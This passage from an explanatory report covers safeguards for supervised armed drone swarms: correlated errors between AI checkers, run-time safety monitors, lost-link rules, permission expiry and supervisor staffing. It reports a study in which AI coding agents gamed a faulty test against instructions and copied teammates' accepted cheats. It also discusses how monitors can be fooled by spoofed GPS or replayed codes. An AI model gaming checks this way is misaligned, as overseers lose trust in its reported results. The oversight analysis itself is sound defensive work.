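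But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the cases, whereas their individual failure rates imply about 126 if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight versions failed. About half of the faults appeared in two or more versions. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the same one of these angles. The versions that failed together came from both universities, so being taught in the same classroom does not explain the shared failures.

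Knight and Leveson's experiment covered a single small problem. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, but not that it was useless. A recent repetition supports both parts of that judgement. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests were then run on a million cases. Two or more failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

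Voting still reduced failures. A single version failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removes a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them share.

That makes separately written software worthwhile for the few decisions that can do the most harm, such as whether to release a weapon. But a force should not multiply the programs' failure rates together and report the result as its safety record. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence at very high levels of reliability. Checking a claim that two programs fail together once in a billion uses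 would take billions of realistic tests.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Target recognition relies on machine learning, so a force might instead have a second AI model check each target that the first one picks. Two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ both accept a false target at the rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between two checkers' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula to show how much ρ affects the rate at which both checkers make the same error. Two checkers that wrongly accept 10 and 5 per cent of false claims will both accept 0.5 per cent of false claims if their errors are independent, and up to 5 per cent if the better checker errs only where the other does.

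They then had 15 AI language models judge true and false statements. By one way of reading the models' verdicts, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Suppose every drone in the coastal force carries two recognition programs, each wrong 1 per cent of the time, and attacks only if both agree. If the programs' errors were independent, the chance of 48 identical wrong attacks would fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. With a correlation of 0.26, it would fall only to about 0.27 per cent.

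Choosing a checker from a different family had little effect on the actual rate of joint errors in the data. The rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent by one method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent by another, because differences in the models' accuracy mattered more. A buyer should therefore prefer an accurate checker to one that merely has a different maker.

Adding many checkers runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items,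 while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. That figure rests on only 17 problems, so it is imprecise. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors tend to be more strongly correlated.

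All of this evidence comes from language models answering questions in text, a very different task from identifying a boat in rain with a drone's camera, so the correlation could be higher or lower for recognition software. A force can measure it by running both programs on the same large set of labelled images, including unusual and deceptive ones, and counting how often they make the same mistake. Nobody should call the second program an independent check before that test is done.

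### Errors that spread between machines

Machines that start with independent errors can lose that independence when they share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code that tricked the test and told them to report any problem they could not solve. Agents cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone and 94 per cent of the time when they could see a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted.

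Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the team's records still cheated. When an honest agent warned the team before the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 20 per cent cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the warning came afterwards.

This is only a loose analogy for armed drones. The agents were writing code, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Nothing comparable would lead recognition software to imitate a neighbour, but drones do pass target labels to each other. If one drone mistakenly labels a fishing boat a landing craft and seven others adopt the label, the operator sees what look like eight separate sightings of a landing craft.

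Engineers can prevent that without cutting the drones off from each other. Each drone should classify a vessel from its own sensors before it receives a label from any other source, and each report should include its origin so that the software counts each sighting only once. If an operator rejects a label, the network should delete it from every drone's memory. Vaid's results suggest that marking it "rejected" may not be enough, although Vaid has not tested deletion.

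### Automatic safety monitors

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. The instructor understood the danger but could do nothing else. An automatic system then rolled the jet level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

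Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* explains how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, works. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the terrain, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot does not react, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity and hands back control.

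Auto GCAS is an example of a run-time monitor, a small program that checks a more complicated controller and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. The controller can be a person or an AI system. The monitor only has to check whether the aircraft could still stay within its limits after an action, whatever the reason for the action. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this makes the monitor easier to verify, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when they change the main controller. That would be very useful for a drone team that retrains its recognition software every month.

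A monitor has to intervene while it is still possible to avoid crossing the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer avoid the crash. Likewise, a drone flying at 30 metres a second that needs three seconds to turn back must start turning at least 90 metres before the edge of its permitted area. If it carries a bomb that can glide for 400 metres, the monitor also has to check where the bomb could land.

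In testing, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, as Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, so the system addresses a failure that is both common and clearly defined.

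Newer monitors intervene more gently. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew one on a modified F-16. The pilot's commands passed through unchanged when the jet was far from any limit. As the jet approached a limit, the monitor mixed in more of a prepared escape manoeuvre, which could completely replace the pilot's command at the limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the monitor kept the jet within limits on altitude, area and g-force, even when pilots tried to break them. A human was flying each time, so the flights are only indirect evidence about how the monitor would restrain an AI pilot.

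An armed drone could carry a similar monitor for its engagement limits. The monitor would block any attack outside the permitted area, after the permitted time or beyond the permitted number, regardless of the recognition software's output. Of these forms of redundancy, it gives the best protection against 48 drones making the same mistake in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

A monitor offers far less protection against an attack on the wrong target inside the permitted area. Auto GCAS can rely on a stored map because mountains don't move, but no such map exists for fishing boats. A monitor would therefore let a drone attack a fishing boat inside that area. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor's guarantees no longer hold if the real machine behaves very differently from the model on which they are based, and that a monitor is no substitute for a sound main controller.

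Monitors can share failures with the systems they watch. If a drone's navigation and monitor use the same GPS receiver and an enemy feeds it false signals, both will show the drone inside its permitted area when it is actually over a town. An armed drone's monitor needs its own clock, power supply and way of estimating position. It should also control a physical switch in the weapon's firing circuit, because without one a fault in the main computer could bypass the monitor.

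A safety function can also cause an accident. The drone boat that capsized a towboat off California in 2025 was following a rule to stay 80 metres from other objects. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its three requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions" because a needless pull-up could endanger the pilot. Stopping an armed drone from firing is usually less dangerous, so the drone's monitor can intervene more readily. The main exception is a drone protecting people from an incoming attack.

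### A second human check

A human reviewer can notice that a target makes no sense, but a monitor that checks areas and times cannot. Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two work separately. If each misses 10 per cent of bad targets and they judge independently, both miss 1 per cent. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and accepts it without checking half the time, both miss 5.5 per cent (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)).

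Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second is therefore an easy improvement, but giving the second reviewer different information helps more. By the official account, three groups of operators mistook Lieutenant White's jet for a missile in 2003, but because they relied on similar displays, they were far from being three independent checks. A second reviewer in the coastal force could look at shipping records or a recent satellite picture while the first looks at the drone's video.

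Some evidence suggests that adding a person to an AI check helps more than adding another AI model. In Kohli's tests, panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine AI models. The human figures are estimates that treat the people as interchangeable, and the task was judging sentences without time pressure. Tired officers from one unit, trained on one system, might well be more alike in their judgments.

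Starting and stopping an attack need opposite rules. Requiring two people to approve an attack makes a wrong attack less likely, but requiring two people to agree on a stop order makes the order less reliable. If two supervisors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a problem, a stop order fails 19 per cent of the time when both must give it and 1 per cent of the time when either can. One person should therefore be able to stop the force, and it should take two to resume. One mistaken supervisor could then halt a defence that troops need, so the second person needed to resume it must be available quickly.

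A second reviewer also uses up scarce attention. Having two people approve every course change makes little sense, and a defence against missiles may leave no time for a second approval. Two-person checks are most valuable for slower decisions with large consequences, such as extending the engagement limits, releasing a whole group or loading new recognition software onto all 48 drones. The software update can give every drone the same fault in one evening, though it may look like the most routine of these decisions.

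### When extra safeguards backfire

The American political scientist Martin Landau defended redundancy in 1969 against reformers who saw overlapping government offices as waste. He borrowed engineers' calculation that each parallel part reduces the chance of total failure, so an organisation can be more reliable than any of its offices. The argument holds when each part can do the job alone and the parts fail for different reasons, as when a navigator carries a paper chart as a backup to a satellite receiver.

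*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) questions how far this reasoning applies to guarding American nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 2001, experts had urged Congress to add guards. Sagan raised three objections: one failure could affect all the guards, each guard might rely on the others to act, and the extra protection might encourage people to take greater risks.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a generic security system. The results supported two of the three objections, including the one about shared failures. The model started from Sagan's own assumptions, so it is better evidence that the reasoning is coherent than that real guards behave this way. The objections describe conditions in which Landau's arithmetic gives the wrong answer, but they do not prove that extra guards are useless. A military force can check for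 those conditions before it adds a safeguard.

An extra safeguard can be a problem if it has the same weakness as the existing ones or can do damage of its own. An extra guard at a nuclear site, for example, is one more person who might help a thief. Suppose each person who can widen a drone force's engagement limits has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a traitor or having a stolen password. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 0.5 per cent with five such people and almost 5 per cent with fifty. This danger is much smaller if the additional people can only refuse an attack, although a traitor among them could still stop the force from defending itself.

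Adding a second reviewer can make a force less safe if each reviewer assumes that the other is paying attention. One careful reviewer who misses 10 per cent of bad targets is better than two careless ones who each miss more than about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 0.32 is just over 0.10. Reviewers are likely to rely on each other when nobody can tell who did the checking. The remedy is to plant errors in exercises and score each reviewer separately, because a unit that records only the pair's joint decision will not notice that one of them has stopped looking.

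The objection about risk-taking applies when the people who feel safer also decide how much danger to accept. If a monitor cuts wrong attacks by 90 per cent, but a reassured commander then sends the drones into a harbour where mistakes are ten times as likely, civilians are no safer than before. In 2003, the standby order for Patriot launchers may similarly have reassured commanders enough to leave the system in automatic mode, with that order as the only barrier left.

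A force can guard against this by keeping its old engagement limits when it adds a new safeguard. It can relax them later if wrong attacks stay rare during exercises in the more dangerous setting. The officer who approves the change should not be the one who wants to use the drones that day.

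## What should autonomous systems do when communications fail?

A commander who has set engagement limits too loosely can tighten them later only if the drones can still receive orders. When an enemy jams the link with radio noise, the supervisor can no longer see what the drones see or call them back. Jamming is also the strongest practical argument for autonomy, because software can take over and keep a drone fighting without the link, but nobody can correct the drone while the link is down.

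CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says jamming, the loss of GPS and heavy losses are pushing Russia beyond remote control. But Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in mid-2025 that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets, and some communication with that operator. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukraine's use of AI as partial, improving particular functions such as steering over the last stretch to a target.

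### Six responses to a lost link

People decide before launch what an autonomous system will do if it loses its communications link. The main options differ in how much fighting power they give up and in what can go wrong.

| Response | Military cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The mission ends | The route can reveal the launch site, and friendly gunners may fire on the drone |
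| Circle and wait | The battery runs down | The enemy can shoot the drone down, and the scene below changes |
| Land | The force probably loses the drone | Civilians or the enemy may find a live munition |
| Continue unarmed | The drone scouts but cannot attack | It may stray or collide |
| Finish an approved attack | Very little | The target may have surrendered, or civilians may have come close |
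| Seek new targets | Least of all | Nobody can correct a wrong choice |

The right response depends on what the drone is doing when the link fails. In the invented coastal force, a drone on its way to the search area could keep flying with its weapon locked, since the link may come back. A drone two seconds from a landing craft that an operator has selected should usually complete its dive, because breaking off might send the warhead somewhere nobody chose. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target without a data link. Operators flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive, as Just Security explains.

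An instruction to finish an approved attack is much riskier when the target is twenty minutes away, as the scattered tanks were. The approval's time limit must therefore keep running after the link fails, however good the drone's guidance is.

If a jammer cuts off all 48 aerial drones at once and they all fly home by the shortest route, they will converge on a small area above their own troops. Planners therefore need to give each group its own height, route and landing place, and tell the air-defence battery's crew all of these in advance.

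### The clause on lost communications

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons would not select or attack any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. A drone that lost contact could therefore finish an approved attack but not choose new targets.

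The 2023 version drops the clause and leaves only the general rule about ending an engagement or asking an operator.

The change has only a modest effect on senior review. In 2012 the clause was a condition for skipping that review, so officials could still review and approve a weapon that hunted for targets after losing its link. Under the 2023 text, such a weapon has a mode intended for autonomous use and normally needs the same kind of review. Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", which is mostly right on this point. But a tester could check a drone against the old clause by cutting its link and watching what it did. Under the new wording, officials may first have to decide whether a fallback counts as an "intended" mode.

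Under both versions of the directive, an operator-supervised weapon must let its operator stop an attack even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the Department of Defense includes jamming among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions imply that a supervised weapon needs some way for its operator to intervene during jamming. The armed drones guarding the coastal force's boats are exempt from senior review only because an operator supervises them. If one cheap jammer can end that supervision, they arguably do not qualify for the exemption.

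Officials revising the directive could settle the matter with one sentence stating that no armed system gains any permission by losing its communications link.

### Carrying a commander's judgement forward

Once a drone loses its communications link, the only human judgement still guiding it is what people gave it beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes preparing that judgement formally through an advance control directive. This is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

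Under Devitt's proposal, the commander works through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They slow down fast engagements so that people can examine each decision, and speed up long, dull patrols so that people stay alert. The commander then signs a document that sets out:

- what the machine can do, where it is vulnerable, and the terrain and weather in which it is dependable
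- which missions it may carry out, and within what limits
- the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for each function
- safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and record-keeping

During the mission, the machine compares its surroundings with the scenarios in the directive. It records its actions and sends the record to the commander when communications resume.

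This would improve on a hurried order because people would decide the hard cases while they had time to think, and one named commander would answer for the result. But Devitt proposes a planning method and leaves others to set the specific legal and operational limits. The medical comparison is also weak in places. A patient accepts a risk to their own life, whereas a commander accepts risks on behalf of other people. A doctor can also respond to something unforeseen by asking what the patient would have wanted, while a drone can only run its program.

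A drone can be programmed to hold fire whenever its surroundings differ from the plan, but this works only for differences it can detect. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. That figure measures how well the image fits the robot's training, so the "truck" could still be a cardboard decoy.

A drone can check its clock, its position and the number of munitions it has released quite reliably. It can recognise types of vessel less reliably. It cannot detect that two governments agreed a ceasefire ten minutes ago, or that a landing craft's crew has surrendered by radio to somebody ashore. The best protection against missing changes like these is to have the drone's permission to attack expire.

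### How an expiry time limits the harm

If a drone flies at speed v for a time t after losing its link, it can reach any point in a circle with this area:

A = π(vt)²

A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in ten minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 707 square kilometres. In two minutes it covers 3 kilometres, and the circle is about 28 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the time. A steady wind moves the circle without changing its size, so in a wind of 10 metres per second, planners should shift the two-minute circle 1.2 kilometres downwind.

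No drone can search its whole circle. If its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, it searches at most 3 square kilometres in ten minutes and 0.6 in two. Eight drones could search up to 24 square kilometres in ten minutes and 4.8 in two. With one fishing boat for every 4 square kilometres, they would meet about six boats in ten minutes but only about one in two. Harm could happen anywhere in the circle, but the searched area is a better guide to how much harm to expect.

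An expiry time on permission to attack works best if the drone must keep receiving renewals to retain that permission. Suppose the control station sends a coded renewal every 20 seconds, and each drone locks its weapon two minutes after the last one it received. A short interruption has no effect, but after a long one the drone can still fly and cannot attack. An enemy can jam an ordinary stop order, whereas prolonged jamming of the renewals locks the weapons. Each renewal needs a fresh code, or an enemy could record an old renewal and replay it to keep the weapons armed.

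Automatic renewals show only that the radio works, and they will keep 48 drones armed all night even if the supervisor has fallen asleep. A person should therefore also have to confirm the mission at longer intervals, perhaps every ten minutes, after checking where each group is and what it is doing. When a lost link returns, the weapon should stay locked until a person approves its use again, because the supervisor has missed whatever happened while the link was down.

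The best expiry time depends on how long interruptions usually last. If 95 of 100 interruptions in exercises end within 90 seconds, a two-minute limit will disrupt few missions. If jamming typically lasts for hours, extending the limit to ten minutes would save hardly any missions and would still allow the larger circle.

### Backup links, relays and fibre-optic cable

Expiry times matter less if the link rarely fails completely. American communications planners often list four means of communication in order of preference: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The coastal force might use its normal radio network, then a satellite link, then a slow radio on a different frequency band, and finally a visual signal such as a flare that the drones' cameras can recognise.

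Slow radio links deserve more attention than they usually get. Live video might need 2 million bits a second, while a renewal of permission or an order to hold fire could travel at 100 bits a second. At the same transmitter power, each bit of the slower message carries 20,000 times as much energy, which makes the message much harder to jam. But a supervisor who receives no pictures should use such a link only to restrain a drone, not to approve a new target.

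A relay drone can carry signals over hills or past the range of a ground station. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers have reportedly introduced drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and relay signals to other drones, extending their reach to up to 60 kilometres. The jam-resistant cable covers most of the distance, with radio used only for the last part. This would suit a supervised swarm, but shooting down the repeater would cut off the whole swarm unless it had a second one.

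Fibre can also connect an operator to a single attack drone. The cable unwinds from a spool as the drone flies, carrying commands out and video back without a radio signal. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber Optic* (2026) dates Russia's first use of these drones to 2023, while RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* reports that Ukrainian troops first recorded their use in combat in autumn 2024. According to the Atlantic Council, the drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025.

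Cable lengths vary widely. United24 Media's *Can Fiber Optic Drones Be Stopped?* lists ranges of 5, 10, 20 and up to 40 to 50 kilometres. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable* reported that Ptashka Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, released footage in December 2025 of strikes it said reached up to 50 kilometres. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) gives the same maximum and describes Hezbollah adopting the weapon.

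A fiber-optic drone's picture quality may be as valuable for supervision as its range. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* explains that the clear image helps operators tell real vehicles from decoys. It should also help operators notice civilians if they are looking for them.

The drawbacks of fibre-optic cable are weight, waste and, increasingly, price. A longer cable needs a bigger reel, and discarded fibre now covers Ukrainian wheat fields. A buyer told 404 Media in 2026 that a 50-kilometre spool had risen from $300 to about $2,500, and that crews were using fibre less than before. At that price, cable for one flight of all 48 drones in the coastal force would cost about $120,000, up from $14,400. Drones that cross paths in a coordinated search could also tangle their lines. Fibre is therefore better suited to controlling a few important drones than to connecting a large swarm. Cables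 also break, so even these few drones need a safe lost-link behaviour.

### CODE, Spiderweb and the V2U

Drones have already coordinated attacks without a communications link, at least against simulated targets. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes CODE, a programme to give existing uncrewed aircraft software that could cope with poor communications. DARPA (2018) reported a three-week trial with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human mission commander gave the aircraft objectives, and testers then cut off their communications and GPS for extended periods. Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration* reports that the aircraft searched for and "engaged" both planned targets and others that appeared during the mission.

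In February 2019, six real Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft flew four demonstration runs over the Arizona desert. According to DARPA (2019), they completed their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable.

Unmanned Systems Technology's *DARPA Demonstrates UAS Autonomy and Collaboration* (2018) says the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" without live human direction. The trials are good evidence that software can keep a group working towards its objectives through jamming, but weak evidence that it would choose targets safely, because a virtual target does not test whether a drone can tell a missile launcher from a lorry. The 2012 clause also barred semi-autonomous weapons without a link from attacking newly discovered targets that an operator had not selected beforehand.

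Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, left more of the decision to people. Small quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia, and operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, each drone also had software that could adjust its course after it lost the radio signal, pick out and rank targets with its camera, and detonate on impact. The fallback was close to finishing an approved attack, with some choice left to the software. It is unclear how many drones lost their links and used it. Airfields also suit such software unusually well, because parked aircraft stay still and few civilian objects look like bombers.

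Russia's V2U may have gone further. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a small propeller-driven drone with a 2.9-kilogram warhead, first used in combat in February 2025. The recovered hardware includes a good camera, an Nvidia computing module, a 128-gigabyte drive, and a router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate says the drone can search for and select targets with AI. The parts show the drone could run such software, but not what the software did in any particular attack. In *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, Calibre Defence also suspects there is a lot of nuance behind the claim.

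Sources disagree about whether the Russian V2U drone has a control link. Long War Journal reports that an operator can fly it by hand over the mobile phone network. CSIS judges it likely to be fully autonomous, partly because Ukrainian analysts found no components for operator control in the drones they examined. The Russians appear to have changed the design over time, so each account could be true of a different version.

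The most troubling report comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a specialist who works closely with the Ukrainian military. He says that in May 2025 seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk, using colours painted on their wings to recognise one another, then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and at people in a nearby market.

If software chose those targets, it may have failed to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Long War Journal points out that the programmers might instead have set it to attack civilian vehicles, because Ukrainian troops often use them. If the phone link was working, an operator could have chosen the targets. Investigators would need the drones' software or flight records to know. The incident is a plausible example of what "seek new targets" could mean in a populated place, but it doesn't prove what happens when an autonomous drone loses its link.

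### Could an enemy disarm the force by jamming it?

If a force's drones lock their weapons when they lose contact, its enemy has an obvious reason to jam their communications. If the enemy jams the whole shore for an hour during a landing, the coastal force's radio-controlled drones will begin no new attacks after the first two minutes. A rival whose drones keep seeking and attacking targets without contact will have a real advantage during that hour.

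The force can reduce this disadvantage without giving up supervision. Some of its drones can finish attacks that operators approved shortly before the jamming began, and others can keep scouting with their weapons locked. The crewed battery can keep firing because its operators sit beside their controls. The force can also attack the jammers. RBC-Ukraine reports that crews use fibre-optic drones against jamming equipment to clear the way for ordinary attack drones. Even eight fibre-optic drones could therefore restore the links of the other 40.

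These measures may fail against an enemy with many jammers. A commander might then reasonably want some drones to choose targets without a link. The commander should make that decision before launch, and only for a weapon that senior officials have approved for autonomous use, in a place where mistakes are unlikely. For example, the commander could allow attacks on landing craft within one kilometre of a mined and evacuated beach, for 20 minutes, with one munition per drone. The permission would apply whether or not the link was working. If losing the link triggered it, enemy jamming or a faulty antenna would determine when the drones started choosing their own targets.

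In a crowded bay under heavy jamming, a supervised force will sometimes let through a landing craft that an unsupervised force would have hit. A commander who finds that unacceptable should buy more cable, relays and crewed weapons before the war, because lengthening the timer during a battle would shift the risk to whoever else is in the bay.

### How to rehearse link loss

A unit can run a drill for losing communications on a range with dummy munitions, though the 2023 directive's rules on training and testing do not prescribe one. The exercise staff cut the link without warning at different points: on the way out, during the search, just after an operator has approved a target, and in the last seconds of a dive. They should sometimes cut off one drone, sometimes a group, and sometimes all 48.

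The staff should include awkward failures as well as clean ones. A drone may receive orders but be unable to reply, or the link may come and go every few seconds. A team playing the enemy can replay an old renewal code or feed the drones false GPS signals. After the link fails, a fishing boat should enter the area, and the staff should announce a ceasefire that the drones cannot hear. The unit passes a run only if:

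- no drone releases a munition after its permission expires, or at a target that nobody selected
- every drone stays inside its area and carries out the response in its orders
- within 30 seconds, the supervisor can name the drones that are out of contact and say what each will do next
- no weapon unlocks after the link returns until a person approves it

A single weapon release outside the limits should fail the whole exercise and ground that version of the software until engineers find the cause. A slow supervisor needs more practice or fewer drones. The staff should also record how many approved attacks the force lost to jamming, so that commanders can judge the effect of the expiry time.

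A single run without a failure is weak evidence of reliability. After n independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty such runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1 per cent. Cutting communications to 48 drones at once does not count as 48 independent runs, because they all use the same software. Most units would have to simulate the bulk of these runs and use a few dozen live ones to check that the simulation is realistic. The count restarts after a substantial software update, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

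## What force structure keeps enough supervisors?

A unit needs enough trained people on duty to rehearse losing its communications and to cope when it does lose them. Factories can usually build drones faster than schools can train supervisors, so a force that plans its purchases separately from its staffing is likely to run short of supervisors.

### How purchases decide the degree of autonomy

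Suppose the invented coastal force has six supervisors on duty, each looking after eight of its 48 aerial drones, and headquarters sends it 48 more. Each supervisor now has 16 drones, and checking them all at 30 seconds each takes eight minutes instead of four. The commander can keep half the drones on the ground, ask for six more supervisors, or let every drone run twice as long between checks. In the middle of a landing, new supervisors won't arrive in time, and few commanders would leave working weapons unused. The drones will therefore run unchecked for longer, even though nobody has judged that to be safe.

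Official reviews may miss this. The Pentagon's senior review approves a type of weapon, and buying twice as many of an approved drone would not obviously count as a substantial change. CSIS proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that commands munitions and directs a force. Reviewers could then ask how many drones the software lets one person control and require a new approval if that number rises.

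A shortage of people is often a reason for buying drones. Bolen (2025), in *Achtung-Swarm!*, proposes large American drone formations partly because recruiting problems limit the size of the armed forces. The same problems will make it hard to find supervisors.

The commander should limit how many drones fly at once, since spare drones in crates do no harm. One person can supervise nine drones crossing open water, but only two among fishing boats if each needs checking every 30 seconds. Sending a group of eight among the boats would occupy four of the six supervisors, leaving two to supervise up to 18 drones on their way there. At most 26 drones could then fly, and the other 22 would have to wait.

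### Staffing 48 drones day and night

The coastal force needs 21 people to supervise all 48 drones around the clock, with six supervisors and one reserve on each of three eight-hour shifts. If drones often have to wait for attention, one person can handle only five, so each shift needs ten supervisors and one reserve, for a total of 33 people.

The reserve is necessary because if one of six supervisors falls ill and nobody steps in, the other five have 9.6 drones each, which is over even the theoretical limit of nine. Suppose each person is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A shift of six would be short-handed 26 per cent of the time, and adding a seventh person would cut that to 4 per cent. The larger shift of ten supervisors and one reserve would still be short-handed 10 per cent of the time, so it should probably have a second reserve, for a total of 36 people.

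The same reserve cannot also cover breaks. Seven people sharing six posts for eight hours would each get about 69 minutes away from the screen, but nobody would be spare during the shift.

Both totals also assume that nobody takes a day off. Twenty-one people covering seven posts at all hours would each work 56 hours a week. That may be tolerable for a short campaign, but for a permanent watch at 40 hours a week, the force would need 30 people, or 47 at the slower ratio.

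Tiredness could make these figures optimistic. The commanders in DARPA's 2021 swarm exercise worked shifts of about three and a half hours, so their low workload scores are weak evidence of how supervisors would cope in the eighth hour of a night watch. Shift changes are another weak point, because if all six supervisors are replaced at once, none of the new ones is familiar with the situation. Replacing one supervisor every ten minutes would leave at least five people at their screens who have been following events.

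### Three places to put the supervisors

Armed forces can give drones to ordinary units, put them under the crews of tanks, ships or aircraft, or gather them into specialised formations.

| Structure | Supervisors' local knowledge | Capacity for large groups | What works if the autonomous part stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones inside ordinary units | Strong | Low | Most of the unit |
| Mixed teams led from crewed platforms | Strong within the crew's view | Moderate | The crewed platforms and conventional weapons |
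| Specialised drone formations | Weak without good liaison | High | Only drones that people can fly by hand |

A supervisor in an infantry company hears the company's radio and knows which farmhouse the neighbouring platoon has just occupied. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 lacked that kind of knowledge. If a software fault stops the company from using its drones, it still has its rifles, mortars and vehicles.

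But a company cannot spare many people. Keeping one supervisor at a screen day and night takes three soldiers, a tenth of a 30-person platoon. Those soldiers also have to stand guard and fight, and they cannot watch a drone while taking cover from artillery. This structure therefore suits a few drones that work close to the unit.

The Department of Defense (2025) ordered the US Army to field uncrewed systems in every division by the end of 2026. That deadline is for equipment, so a division could meet it and still have too few people to supervise the systems. A division could also spread its drones among infantry companies or concentrate them in one specialised unit, and those choices lead to very different supervision.

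### Britain's mix of crewed and uncrewed systems

Mixed teams put the supervisor in a tank, ship or aircraft near the drones. The supervisor can often see the same ground, and a short radio link is harder to jam than a long one. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 set out such a mix for the Army. About 20 per cent would be crewed platforms, which would control another 40 per cent of reusable systems, such as drones that return from their missions. The last 40 per cent would be expendable, including one-way attack drones, shells and missiles.

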